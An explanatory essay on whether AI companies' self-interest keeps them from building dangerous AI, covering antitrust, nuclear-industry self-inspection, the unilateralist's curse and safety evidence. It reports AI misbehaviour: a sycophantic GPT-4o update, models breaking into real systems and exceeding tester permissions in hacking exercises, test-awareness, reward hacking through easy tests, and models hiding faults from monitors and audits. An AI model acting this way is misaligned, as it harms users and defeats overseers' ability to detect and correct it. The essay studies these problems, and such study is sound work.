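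It is unclear how much antitrust law has held companies back. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to say what safety cooperation they would permit, but that doesn't show it had abandoned a plan because of the law. The uncertainty may have grown since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Private companies can also sue over an agreement even if the government does not object. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance how it would treat a plan. Felstead suspects they haven't because the department might decline to answer and leave them worse off.

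Congress could remove much of the doubt about whether antitrust law allows AI companies to agree to pause. A 1993 law already requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research contracts, but it doesn't cover agreements to limit output. Felstead proposes an exception for temporary pauses tied to specific dangers. He also favours a separate exemption for sharing information about risks, modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law.

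### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

American nuclear power companies are the best example of an industry that restrained itself because its members shared a loss. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident hurt the whole industry, not only the company that ran the plant. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence.

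That December, the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. A team of about 20 people visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from companies other than the one being inspected. They spent two weeks at the plant and about two more on their report.

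INPO graded each plant from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a typical plant in the early 1980s had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* also describes the industry's self-regulation as surprisingly successful. But the figures are INPO's own, and they don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO rather than the government regulator, which inspected the same plants. INPO also failed to prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse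 plant in Ohio, where damage to the reactor vessel's lid in 2002 exposed a weak safety culture.

Nuclear companies had a reason to join because an accident at one could hurt them all. *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, from World Nuclear News, quotes the oil spill commission as saying that an industry's reputation "and perhaps its viability, ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, points out that American liability law also made the companies effectively insure each other against accidents, much as Trout's proposed mutual insurer would do for AI companies.

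INPO could also hurt a company that ignored it. The industry's insurer saw INPO's inspection reports, and a company that INPO suspended would have had trouble getting insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a company. It also reported serious problems at particular plants to the government regulator, which could impose its own penalties.

Voluntary schemes without that kind of support have done worse. The chemical industry started one called Responsible Care after a leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. Askell and colleagues note that experts generally consider it less successful than INPO, perhaps because it has no comparable agreement with a regulator. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The Commission's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis,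 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

AI companies are in a similar position to nuclear companies in some ways. There are only a few frontier developers, and a disaster at one could bring strict regulation on them all. But nuclear companies agreed to inspections only after Three Mile Island, and AI companies haven't yet had an accident that harmed their whole industry as much.

Safety was also easier to combine with profit in nuclear power. The typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output in the early 1980s and more than 91% by 2007, partly because plants had fewer emergency shutdowns, which gave their owners more electricity to sell. And for most of INPO's early history, American power companies served separate areas and hardly competed for customers, so they could let each other's engineers study their reactors without losing business. If an OpenAI engineer spent two weeks inspecting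 an unreleased Google model, the engineer might learn things that would help OpenAI take Google's customers.

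## The case that company leaders misjudge the danger

The race model assumes that each team knows how likely its AI is to cause a disaster, but real company leaders have to guess. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think leaders guess too low and take even their own guesses too lightly. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask why anyone would build a machine that will kill its makers too.

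People who make this case accept that incentives are part of the answer, as in Musk's decision to join the race, but they don't believe incentives explain most of what the companies do.

### How people come to build something that could kill them

Some inventors have been hurt by their own inventions. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. These cases don't show how common such mistakes are, because Yudkowsky and Soares picked them to make a point. After Valier died, his apprentice developed better precautions, which fits Rohin Shah's view that people learn from failures.

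Midgley thought lead was safe, whereas several AI leaders say openly that their work might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think these leaders continue partly out of optimism, because people who overestimate their chances are more likely to start a company. They imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, ignores engineers' letters about problems with the site, and says the chance of trouble is at most 20%. A veteran could base that number on records of past projects, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a beginner gives it because he can't deny the risk and doesn't want to worry people.

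They also think AI researchers have got used to high risks, as anaesthetists once did. In the 1950s anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 patients, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades although researchers studied the problem extensively. That rate was low by the standards of health care, so anaesthetists saw each death as an unpreventable tragedy. In the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, and deaths fell about a hundredfold. This case counts against the view that people use safety tools as soon as they can. But anaesthetists were risking their patients' lives, not their own, so they had less reason to question the risk than AI developers have.

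Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some leaders don't quite believe what they say about the danger. Before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would most likely end the world, but "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Yudkowsky and Soares find no grief or horror in the remark, and their guess is that Altman wasn't picturing dead friends when he made it.

Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, partly agrees with them. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply internalised the stakes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are locked in a race because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. If he is right, a lack of real belief can't explain Anthropic's behaviour. Coxon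 gave up shares to act on his own beliefs, leaving two months before they would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

The last part of the explanation is about who became a company leader. Yudkowsky and Soares write that in 2015, anyone who seriously called superintelligence a threat to everyone's life got puzzled looks and little sympathy. They say that none of the people who already expected alignment to be as hard as launching rockets founded OpenAI, and that its founders had found a way to convince themselves things would be fine. This kind of selection could put overconfident people in charge even if the average person who studied the question judged it well. It doesn't show that the founders were wrong, though, since people who correctly saw a low risk would also have been more willing to start a company.

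A few influential people may not regard human extinction as a loss. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The self-interest argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks this way, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider such views rare.

### Bridges and the end of civilisation

Dario Amodei estimated a 10 to 25% chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with bridges, which they say engineers generally design to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, though they cite no source for that figure. Taken at face value, Amodei's estimate is at least 10,000 times as high.

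The two numbers measure different things. The bridge figure is a design target for one structure over a fixed period, and engineers check it with calculations and measurements. Amodei's figure is a personal guess about AI from all developers, with no time limit, and its wording would include catastrophes caused by people using AI as well as by AI itself. Amodei also couldn't eliminate the risk by closing Anthropic, because other developers would remain, whereas an engineer can eliminate a bridge's risk by not building it.

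These differences make the ratio of 10,000 fairly meaningless, but they don't make the risk acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a rough guess can be too low as easily as too high. They think people should be more worried, not less, because developers keep making AI more capable without any better way to estimate the danger.

### What insiders say about the odds

Amodei has described the risk differently over the years. In 2023 he said there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk that AI would go wrong (Fortune, 2023). In 2025, when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). By September 2026 he no longer wanted to give a single number. He told CNN that the chance of disaster is very low if people take the right paths and higher if they take the wrong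 ones (International Business Times, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*).

One can reasonably say that the risk depends on what people do and still estimate an overall risk. If there is a 70% chance that the world takes a path with a 2% risk and a 30% chance that it takes one with a 40% risk, the overall risk is 13.4%, close to Amodei's starting figure.

Other well-known estimates are answers to different questions. Of those below, Legg's and Leike's come from *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Hubinger's from CBS News, and Musk's and Hinton's from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

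| Who | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | As high as 20% | AI destroying humanity |
| Jan Leike, former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team | Between 10% and 90% | p(doom), with no fixed definition |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |
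| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | AI causing human extinction |

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave no number but called the underlying risk "pretty high". He is optimistic because he expects humanity to rally as the risk rises, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). His reasoning resembles the self-interest argument, and it holds only if people notice the risk rising.

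Hinton no longer works for an AI company, yet his estimate is in the same range as those of people who do. This counts against the idea that leaders give low numbers to protect their businesses. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that Hinton's estimate is too low as well. But if the leaders' estimates are about right, their mistake would be treating a risk of 10% or more as acceptable.

### When the most optimistic company decides

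Even if company leaders judge the danger correctly on average, the industry may still act on too low an estimate of it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. They compare this with an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

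Suppose that building a certain AI system would do more harm than good. Each company estimates the system's value and builds it if the estimate is above zero. The true value is −1, and each company's error comes from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company then wrongly decides to build whenever its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If *n* companies judge independently and each has a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one builds is

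1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of five companies has an 84% chance of judging the danger correctly, the chance that at least one misjudges it and builds the system is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%, even though all of them want what is best for everyone.

The result depends heavily on whether the companies make the same mistakes and whether they compare notes:

| How the five companies decide | Chance that the mistake goes ahead |
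|---|---|
| They judge independently and act alone | 58% |
| Half the time they all reach the same judgement, and otherwise they judge independently | 37% |
| They always reach the same judgement | 16% |
| They judge independently, then obey a majority vote | 3% |
| They average their independent estimates and act on the result | 1% |

Averaging works so well because independent errors tend to cancel out. If all five companies rely on the same faulty test, their errors don't cancel, and neither a vote nor an average reduces the risk below 16%. Real AI companies share enough staff and methods that their errors are probably correlated. That correlation makes one company less likely to go ahead against the judgement of the rest, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that a system is safe.

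In the model, companies are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, companies lean towards optimism. If companies overestimate the system's value by half a standard deviation on average, each has a 31% chance of wrongly building it, and the chance that at least one of five independent companies does so rises to 84%.

A sensible company could correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision to build matters only if all the others have declined, and in that case it is probably the one that has made a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when a typical project is as likely to be good as bad, each of four companies should build only if its estimate of the project's value is above 1. This rule cuts the chance that somebody builds a project with a true value of −1 from about 50% to 9%, and a project with a true value of +1 would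 still go ahead 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore argues that the curse mostly affects actors who ignore their own fallibility, and that people are wrong to treat it as a flaw in collective action in general. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this reasoning well in practice, and an overconfident founder seems especially unlikely to.

Voting also has a problem, because a vote among those able to carry out a project may leave out people who judged it harmful and so never acquired the means. A vote among AI companies would exclude anyone who took the danger seriously enough not to start an AI company.

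*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also describe a case where restraint worked, in which American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference the following February agreed on guidelines.

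### Better information and honest disagreement

Company leaders see unreleased models and internal test results that their critics don't. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei complains that some people think about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He argues that people who make the classic case for doom mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. They argue that training on many kinds of task will teach an AI to seek power, since power helps with nearly all of them. In his experience, models have a complicated mixture of humanlike motives instead of one fixed goal, and people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often a neat story about it turns out to be wrong. He still considers misalignment a real risk.

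Insiders also disagree about the danger, so inside information doesn't settle the matter. Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, says that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. Anthropic's information about its own models is also limited. Its investor prospectus warns that models may detect when the company is testing them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

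Leaders and critics may disagree in good faith. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom) at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. When experts disagree this much, someone who settles on 15% isn't obviously deluding themselves. But the unilateralist's curse can arise even when the disagreement is honest, because it requires only that opinions vary and that companies can act alone.

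### A careful developer at the front

Anthropic's main justification for building powerful AI is that if others will build it anyway, the world is safer with a careful developer among the leaders. This conflicts with the unilateralist's curse, which assumes that a project has the same value whoever carries it out. Amodei also told TIME, in *Inside Anthropic*, that identifying the dangers is "an empirical question", and that answering it requires building and studying powerful systems. He hopes that competition on safety will start a "race to the top". His supporters can cite the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published after Anthropic published its own. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026), he added in the CNN interview that if Anthropic and its allies go too slowly, the wrong people will be in charge of the technology.

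Whether a careful newcomer lowers the risk of disaster depends on how safe its own AI is and how its rivals respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first very powerful AI would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster if any existing company built it, but only 10% if the newcomer did. If the newcomer has a one in four chance of being first, its entry cuts the overall risk from 30% to 25%. If its rivals also copy its methods and get their own risk down to 20%, the overall risk falls to 17.5%. But if the extra competition makes the rivals hurry, and their risk rises to 40%, the overall risk rises to 32.5%. The newcomer may also be wrong about how safe its own AI is. If that AI is as dangerous as everyone else's, the newcomer's entry can lower the overall risk only if its rivals become safer by copying its methods.

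Any founder can believe that they are the careful one. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei called it an "outrageous lie" to say that he thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believe is closer to the view Amodei denies holding.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people judge Anthropic too leniently because they compare it with other AI companies. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that Anthropic has changed its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it couldn't meet them. They say a company that feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to stop everybody.

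Amodei has since moved some way towards this. In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. In September 2026 he wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger, and called for limits on the pace of progress across the industry and eventually the world. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's later filing to investors as confirming that it won't slow down unless others do.

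Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. The essay had not proposed a halt, so the release didn't break a promise. Reuters also notes that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. That figure excludes the time researchers spend on safety, and some safety work needs little computing power. Still, it is a small share for a company that justifies being at the front by saying it will be more careful than the others.

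## Would a company see the danger in time?

Self-interest can keep companies from causing a disaster even if their leaders and critics never agree on how likely one is. The leaders only need to recognise a particular dangerous system before it does serious harm. How easily they can do that depends on what is wrong with the system.

Users notice some faults within days. If a chatbot invents court cases, lawyers complain, and the complaints cost the company money until it fixes the problem. Other faults could stay hidden until a system is powerful. For example, an agent might pass every test and misbehave only once it has access to real systems.

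A company acting out of self-interest can deal with visible faults more easily than hidden ones, because visible faults hurt it until they are fixed and it can see whether a repair has worked. A hidden fault does the company no harm until it causes a catastrophe, and a failed repair looks the same as a successful one. Developers who train a system until it stops misbehaving in tests may have removed the fault, or they may have taught the system to misbehave only when nobody is checking.

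### A fault that users noticed in days

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), and many asked it for personal advice.

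The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

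OpenAI checked the update in four ways before the full launch:

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Results looked good, but no test measured flattery |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Flattery was not a reason to block a launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
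| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some said its behaviour felt slightly off |

OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts because trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The company already knew that flattery was a danger. Its staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o for a while, and its written rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but it had no test for flattery that a new version had to pass. The trial also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's view that customers punish bad AI, since these customers at first liked the faulty version.

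OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the faulty model was gone about four days after the release was complete. This was quick, but OpenAI had a working older model ready and lost little by going back to it.

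### Cure or patch?

The new system prompt was a patch, which stops a fault in the cases people have noticed, rather than a cure, which also stops it in cases nobody has tried. Restoring the old model got rid of the faulty version, but OpenAI didn't learn from that how to train a better one.

OpenAI also changed how it approves models. It added tests for flattery and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user ratings looked good. That promise could help with faults that nobody has thought to test for. But somebody still has to decide whether a vague doubt outweighs good numbers, and OpenAI got that decision wrong in April.

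OpenAI did not rule out training on thumbs-up ratings again, and described them as often useful. It did more to repair its checks than to remove the cause, so the pressure towards flattery remains, and the company has to keep balancing it against other signals.

Discussing the episode with Fortune, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

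Patches are tempting partly because models are hard to change. Rohin Shah, who now heads alignment and safety work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that a model has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, including speed and the ability to speak many languages. A change that makes it safer may unexpectedly make it worse at something else. So when a safety problem appears after release, the company mostly adjusts filters around the model, though Shah said filters can't solve everything.

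OpenAI concluded that its "evals won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. That is a reasonable way to learn about flattery, but if a fault's first visible effect is a catastrophe, real-world use would reveal it too late.

### Break-ins that took months to find

Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of the break-ins by its models. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it reported three break-ins in July 2026 after searching about 141,000 records of security tests. The search had missed a set of records, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In those records they found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked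 relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

The evidence had been in Anthropic's files all along. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration mistake, so it may have had no reason to hide what it was doing. A system trying to conceal a break-in would presumably be harder to catch.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found another warning sign when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the testers had allowed and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes.

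A fault that appears in a fifth of runs is easy to find once somebody runs the right test. If it appeared in one run in 1,000, testers would have only about a 4% chance of seeing it in 43 runs. But if a million customers each gave the model a similar task, the fault would still appear about 1,000 times.

Companies can also be wrong about whether their safety tools are working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

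### How much Anthropic could rule out

That disclosure came in a 186-page report in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats known faults separately from faults the company might have missed. Anthropic considers its models "very unlikely" to have a severe, unknown fault that affects their behaviour generally.

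Four kinds of evidence support this conclusion: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how the company trained the current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic says that each makes such a fault "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", so it needs all four to reach "very unlikely". The combination is less convincing if they could fail together. For instance, if today's tests can miss a certain kind of fault, the tests of earlier models may have missed it too, and those models' good record would then be weak evidence that they lacked it.

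In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

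This review was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change any conclusions.

Their doubt about detection matters because passing a test is good news only if a faulty model would probably have failed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that sound models always pass. The chance that a model is faulty even though it passed is then:

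| Chance that the tests catch a faulty model | Chance that a model that passes is faulty |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

A company that overrates its tests will think it is in the top row when it may be near the bottom. AI's limited capabilities can keep everyone safe in the meantime, but companies are working hard to remove those limits.

A company may also be slow to notice that its models have crossed a threshold it set. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at the danger that AI will speed up AI research too much for people to manage. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

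### Tools for hidden faults

Interpretability could in principle reveal a hidden fault before a model acts on it. Anthropic's researchers long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts that people can understand, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

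Researchers are having more success translating a model's internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced one method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One part of an autoencoder compresses information, and another tries to reconstruct the original from the compressed version, which in this method is a description in ordinary language. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have kept much of the information, though a reader could still misunderstand it.

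Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models in use, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The team also uses interpretability to investigate why models misbehaved in incidents such as the break-ins. This is easier than showing that a model has no hidden fault, because the investigators know where to look.

Developers may be able to prevent some faults without detecting them. Shah described one method to 80,000 Hours. Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then the program itself, and it cheats by writing tests that are too easy. In ordinary training, the reward for passing the tests also teaches the model to write easy ones. Shah's team instead rewards each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be. Easy tests earn nothing from the program's later success, even if the overseer would never have noticed the cheating.

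This safety method may also stop the model from taking brilliant steps whose value the overseer can't see. Shah thinks the method could still improve performance at current levels of ability, though he was speculating. The method also addresses only one way that training can go wrong.

### Why Shah expects early signs

In 2019 Shah expected small failures to teach developers what to fix. He still thinks catastrophic misalignment is unlikely and that companies will see many of the problems in advance. He gave several reasons in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself and not for Google.

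He expects AI's abilities to grow smoothly as developers add computing power and research labour, so people can roughly predict the next model's abilities from the last model's. Google DeepMind sets its alarm levels so that a model reaches them well before it is dangerous. If the last model was safely below the alarm level and the next is only slightly more capable, the company can rely on the earlier test for a while.

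Shah also doubts that training will produce a system that patiently waits for power. Companies train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so a model that learns to cheat will probably learn to get a high score within that time. Taking over the world requires much longer-term goals. He accepts that short-term deception might grow into such goals, but he doesn't expect it by default. If he is right, dishonest models should often reveal their dishonesty early, because they have little reason to wait.

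His third reason is that current models have to do much of their hard thinking in writing. In a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use, information passes from earlier layers to later ones. It returns to the earlier layers only through the words the model writes, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through text that people can read. Shah's median guess was that monitoring this text would remain useful for about four or five years. But Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

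Shah concedes that a model's tendency to do harm, as opposed to its ability, could change significantly from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. In a mild example, a single update made GPT-4o much more flattering. Anthropic also lists sudden changes in abilities or tendencies as a limitation of its risk assessment. A safety margin based on the previous model's abilities therefore can't show that the next model is well behaved. If safety depends on good behaviour, Shah says, the company has to test each new model before release.

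Even that may be too late. Shah thinks a misaligned model could cause trouble more easily inside the company that developed it, where staff give it many permissions, and they may start using it long before the public does.

He also told 80,000 Hours that a system might behave well until it knew it was powerful enough to succeed, so safety methods would have to keep working past that point. He takes little comfort from how well present models behave, because they are not yet capable enough to pose the problems that first worried him, such as producing arguments too difficult for people to follow.

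### How much time a warning gives

Shah expects progress to be gradual relative to computing power and labour, but it may be less gradual in calendar time. He suggested watching for an acceleration in a combined score from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. His team had helped the research group Epoch AI develop such a score, and it had risen in a roughly straight line.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast between October 2025 and November 2026 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

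This is compatible with Shah's view, since he counts AI's work as labour and expected that it might eventually make progress much faster. But at the new pace, a safety margin that used to last six months would last just over three, and investigators would have to work almost twice as fast to get the same benefit from a warning. Shah thinks AI could speed up safety research about as much as other AI research if companies give it enough computing power, but he is less confident that governments will keep up.

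Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers and ask what had changed their minds about safety. Shah recalled that, with one exception, they all named an improvement in AI's capabilities, such as the release of GPT-4. This is encouraging for the self-interest argument, because it didn't take a disaster to persuade them. But researchers can learn from a model's capabilities only how much harm a fault could do, not whether the model has one.

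### What would settle the disagreement

Shah told 80,000 Hours that he would change his mind about misalignment if monitors caught a model secretly adding a security hole to its developer's software, and investigators found that it planned to use the hole to copy itself to outside computers. He thinks many others would also consider this a big deal, though he isn't sure it will ever happen. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed fall well short of this, because its models were doing hacking exercises they had been told were simulated.

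Catching such a model would show that the danger was real, but it would also support Shah's belief that companies can see danger coming. The strongest evidence against him on timing would be a severe fault in a model that had passed every test and already had wide access, with no milder version of the fault in earlier models. People might discover such a fault only after a catastrophe.

Years without an incident wouldn't persuade people who expect hidden faults, because a system that behaved well until it had a chance to do harm would produce the same record. A blind test would be more persuasive. One team would train some models with a concealed fault and some without, and another team would try to tell them apart. In January 2026, Anthropic ran an easier test of whether its pre-release audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly. "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an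 overt saboteur", published in Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, reports that they can.

A harder version would use highly capable models that knew about the audits and tried to pass them. If auditors caught all 30 faulty models without flagging any sound ones, they could be about 95% confident that their methods catch at least 90% of faults like these. Sceptics could still object that planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

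## Can safer kinds of AI give companies what they want?

A company that can't tell whether its agent has a hidden fault could instead sell software that only answers questions. Katja Grace's comparison with a calculator suggests that such software might do much of the same work. If customers would pay nearly as much for it, the company would lose little money by being cautious, and self-interest might be enough to make it choose the safer product.

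### Software that only gives advice

The best-known version of this idea comes from Holden Karnofsky (2012). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, would not recommend donating to the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought the institute had overlooked the difference between an agent and a "tool" such as Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver can choose another.

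In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can build a tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the action, which Karnofsky thought was possible in practically all modern software. He therefore expected even very advanced AI to work as a tool by default. People could inspect its reasoning without fearing deliberate deception and test its ideas before acting on them.

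A company might prefer a tool because it could sell the tool's intelligence without the risk of an agent it didn't understand. But Karnofsky didn't claim that every developer would make that choice. Some people had told him that developers would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone who did this would be ignoring ordinary caution out of "shortsighted greed", and would probably ignore safety research too. He proposed stopping them with security measures rather than relying on their self-interest.

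Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that most software doesn't give advice. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture and a trading program places orders, all without human approval. Programmers involve people only where human judgement helps enough to justify consulting them.

He also argued that people couldn't check the most valuable advice. If a tool predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, its users may have to take that on faith. Telling the tool to make its plans understandable creates another problem, because it must then choose words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool predicts a certain and early death, and the patient despairs and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

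Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be the best design. He thought making one safe would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe, so a company couldn't avoid the work by building a tool instead.

The forum post *Tools want to become agents* suggests that if a company asks a tool AI for the best plan, the answer may be to let the AI carry the plan out. A good plan makes the best use of whatever the company has, and the AI may be the most capable thing it owns.

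### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) allows AI to act, but within limits. He imagines a large collection of AI services for tasks such as translating, driving and designing spacecraft, along with a service that develops new services. Together, these services could do anything a general agent could, without any one system pursuing broad goals of its own.

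An engineering firm might use such services in this order:

1. One system discusses the project with the customer and writes a rough description.
2. Another turns the description into a technical specification, which the customer can correct.
3. Others generate designs, simulate them and score the results.
4. People compare the designs that pass and decide what to build.

Drexler gives several reasons why this would be safer. Developers can test each part separately, restrict its information and memory, and have independently built systems check one another for mistakes. Each task also has limited resources and an endpoint. A system that used resources for anything other than its task would be less efficient, so developers would tend to select against it.

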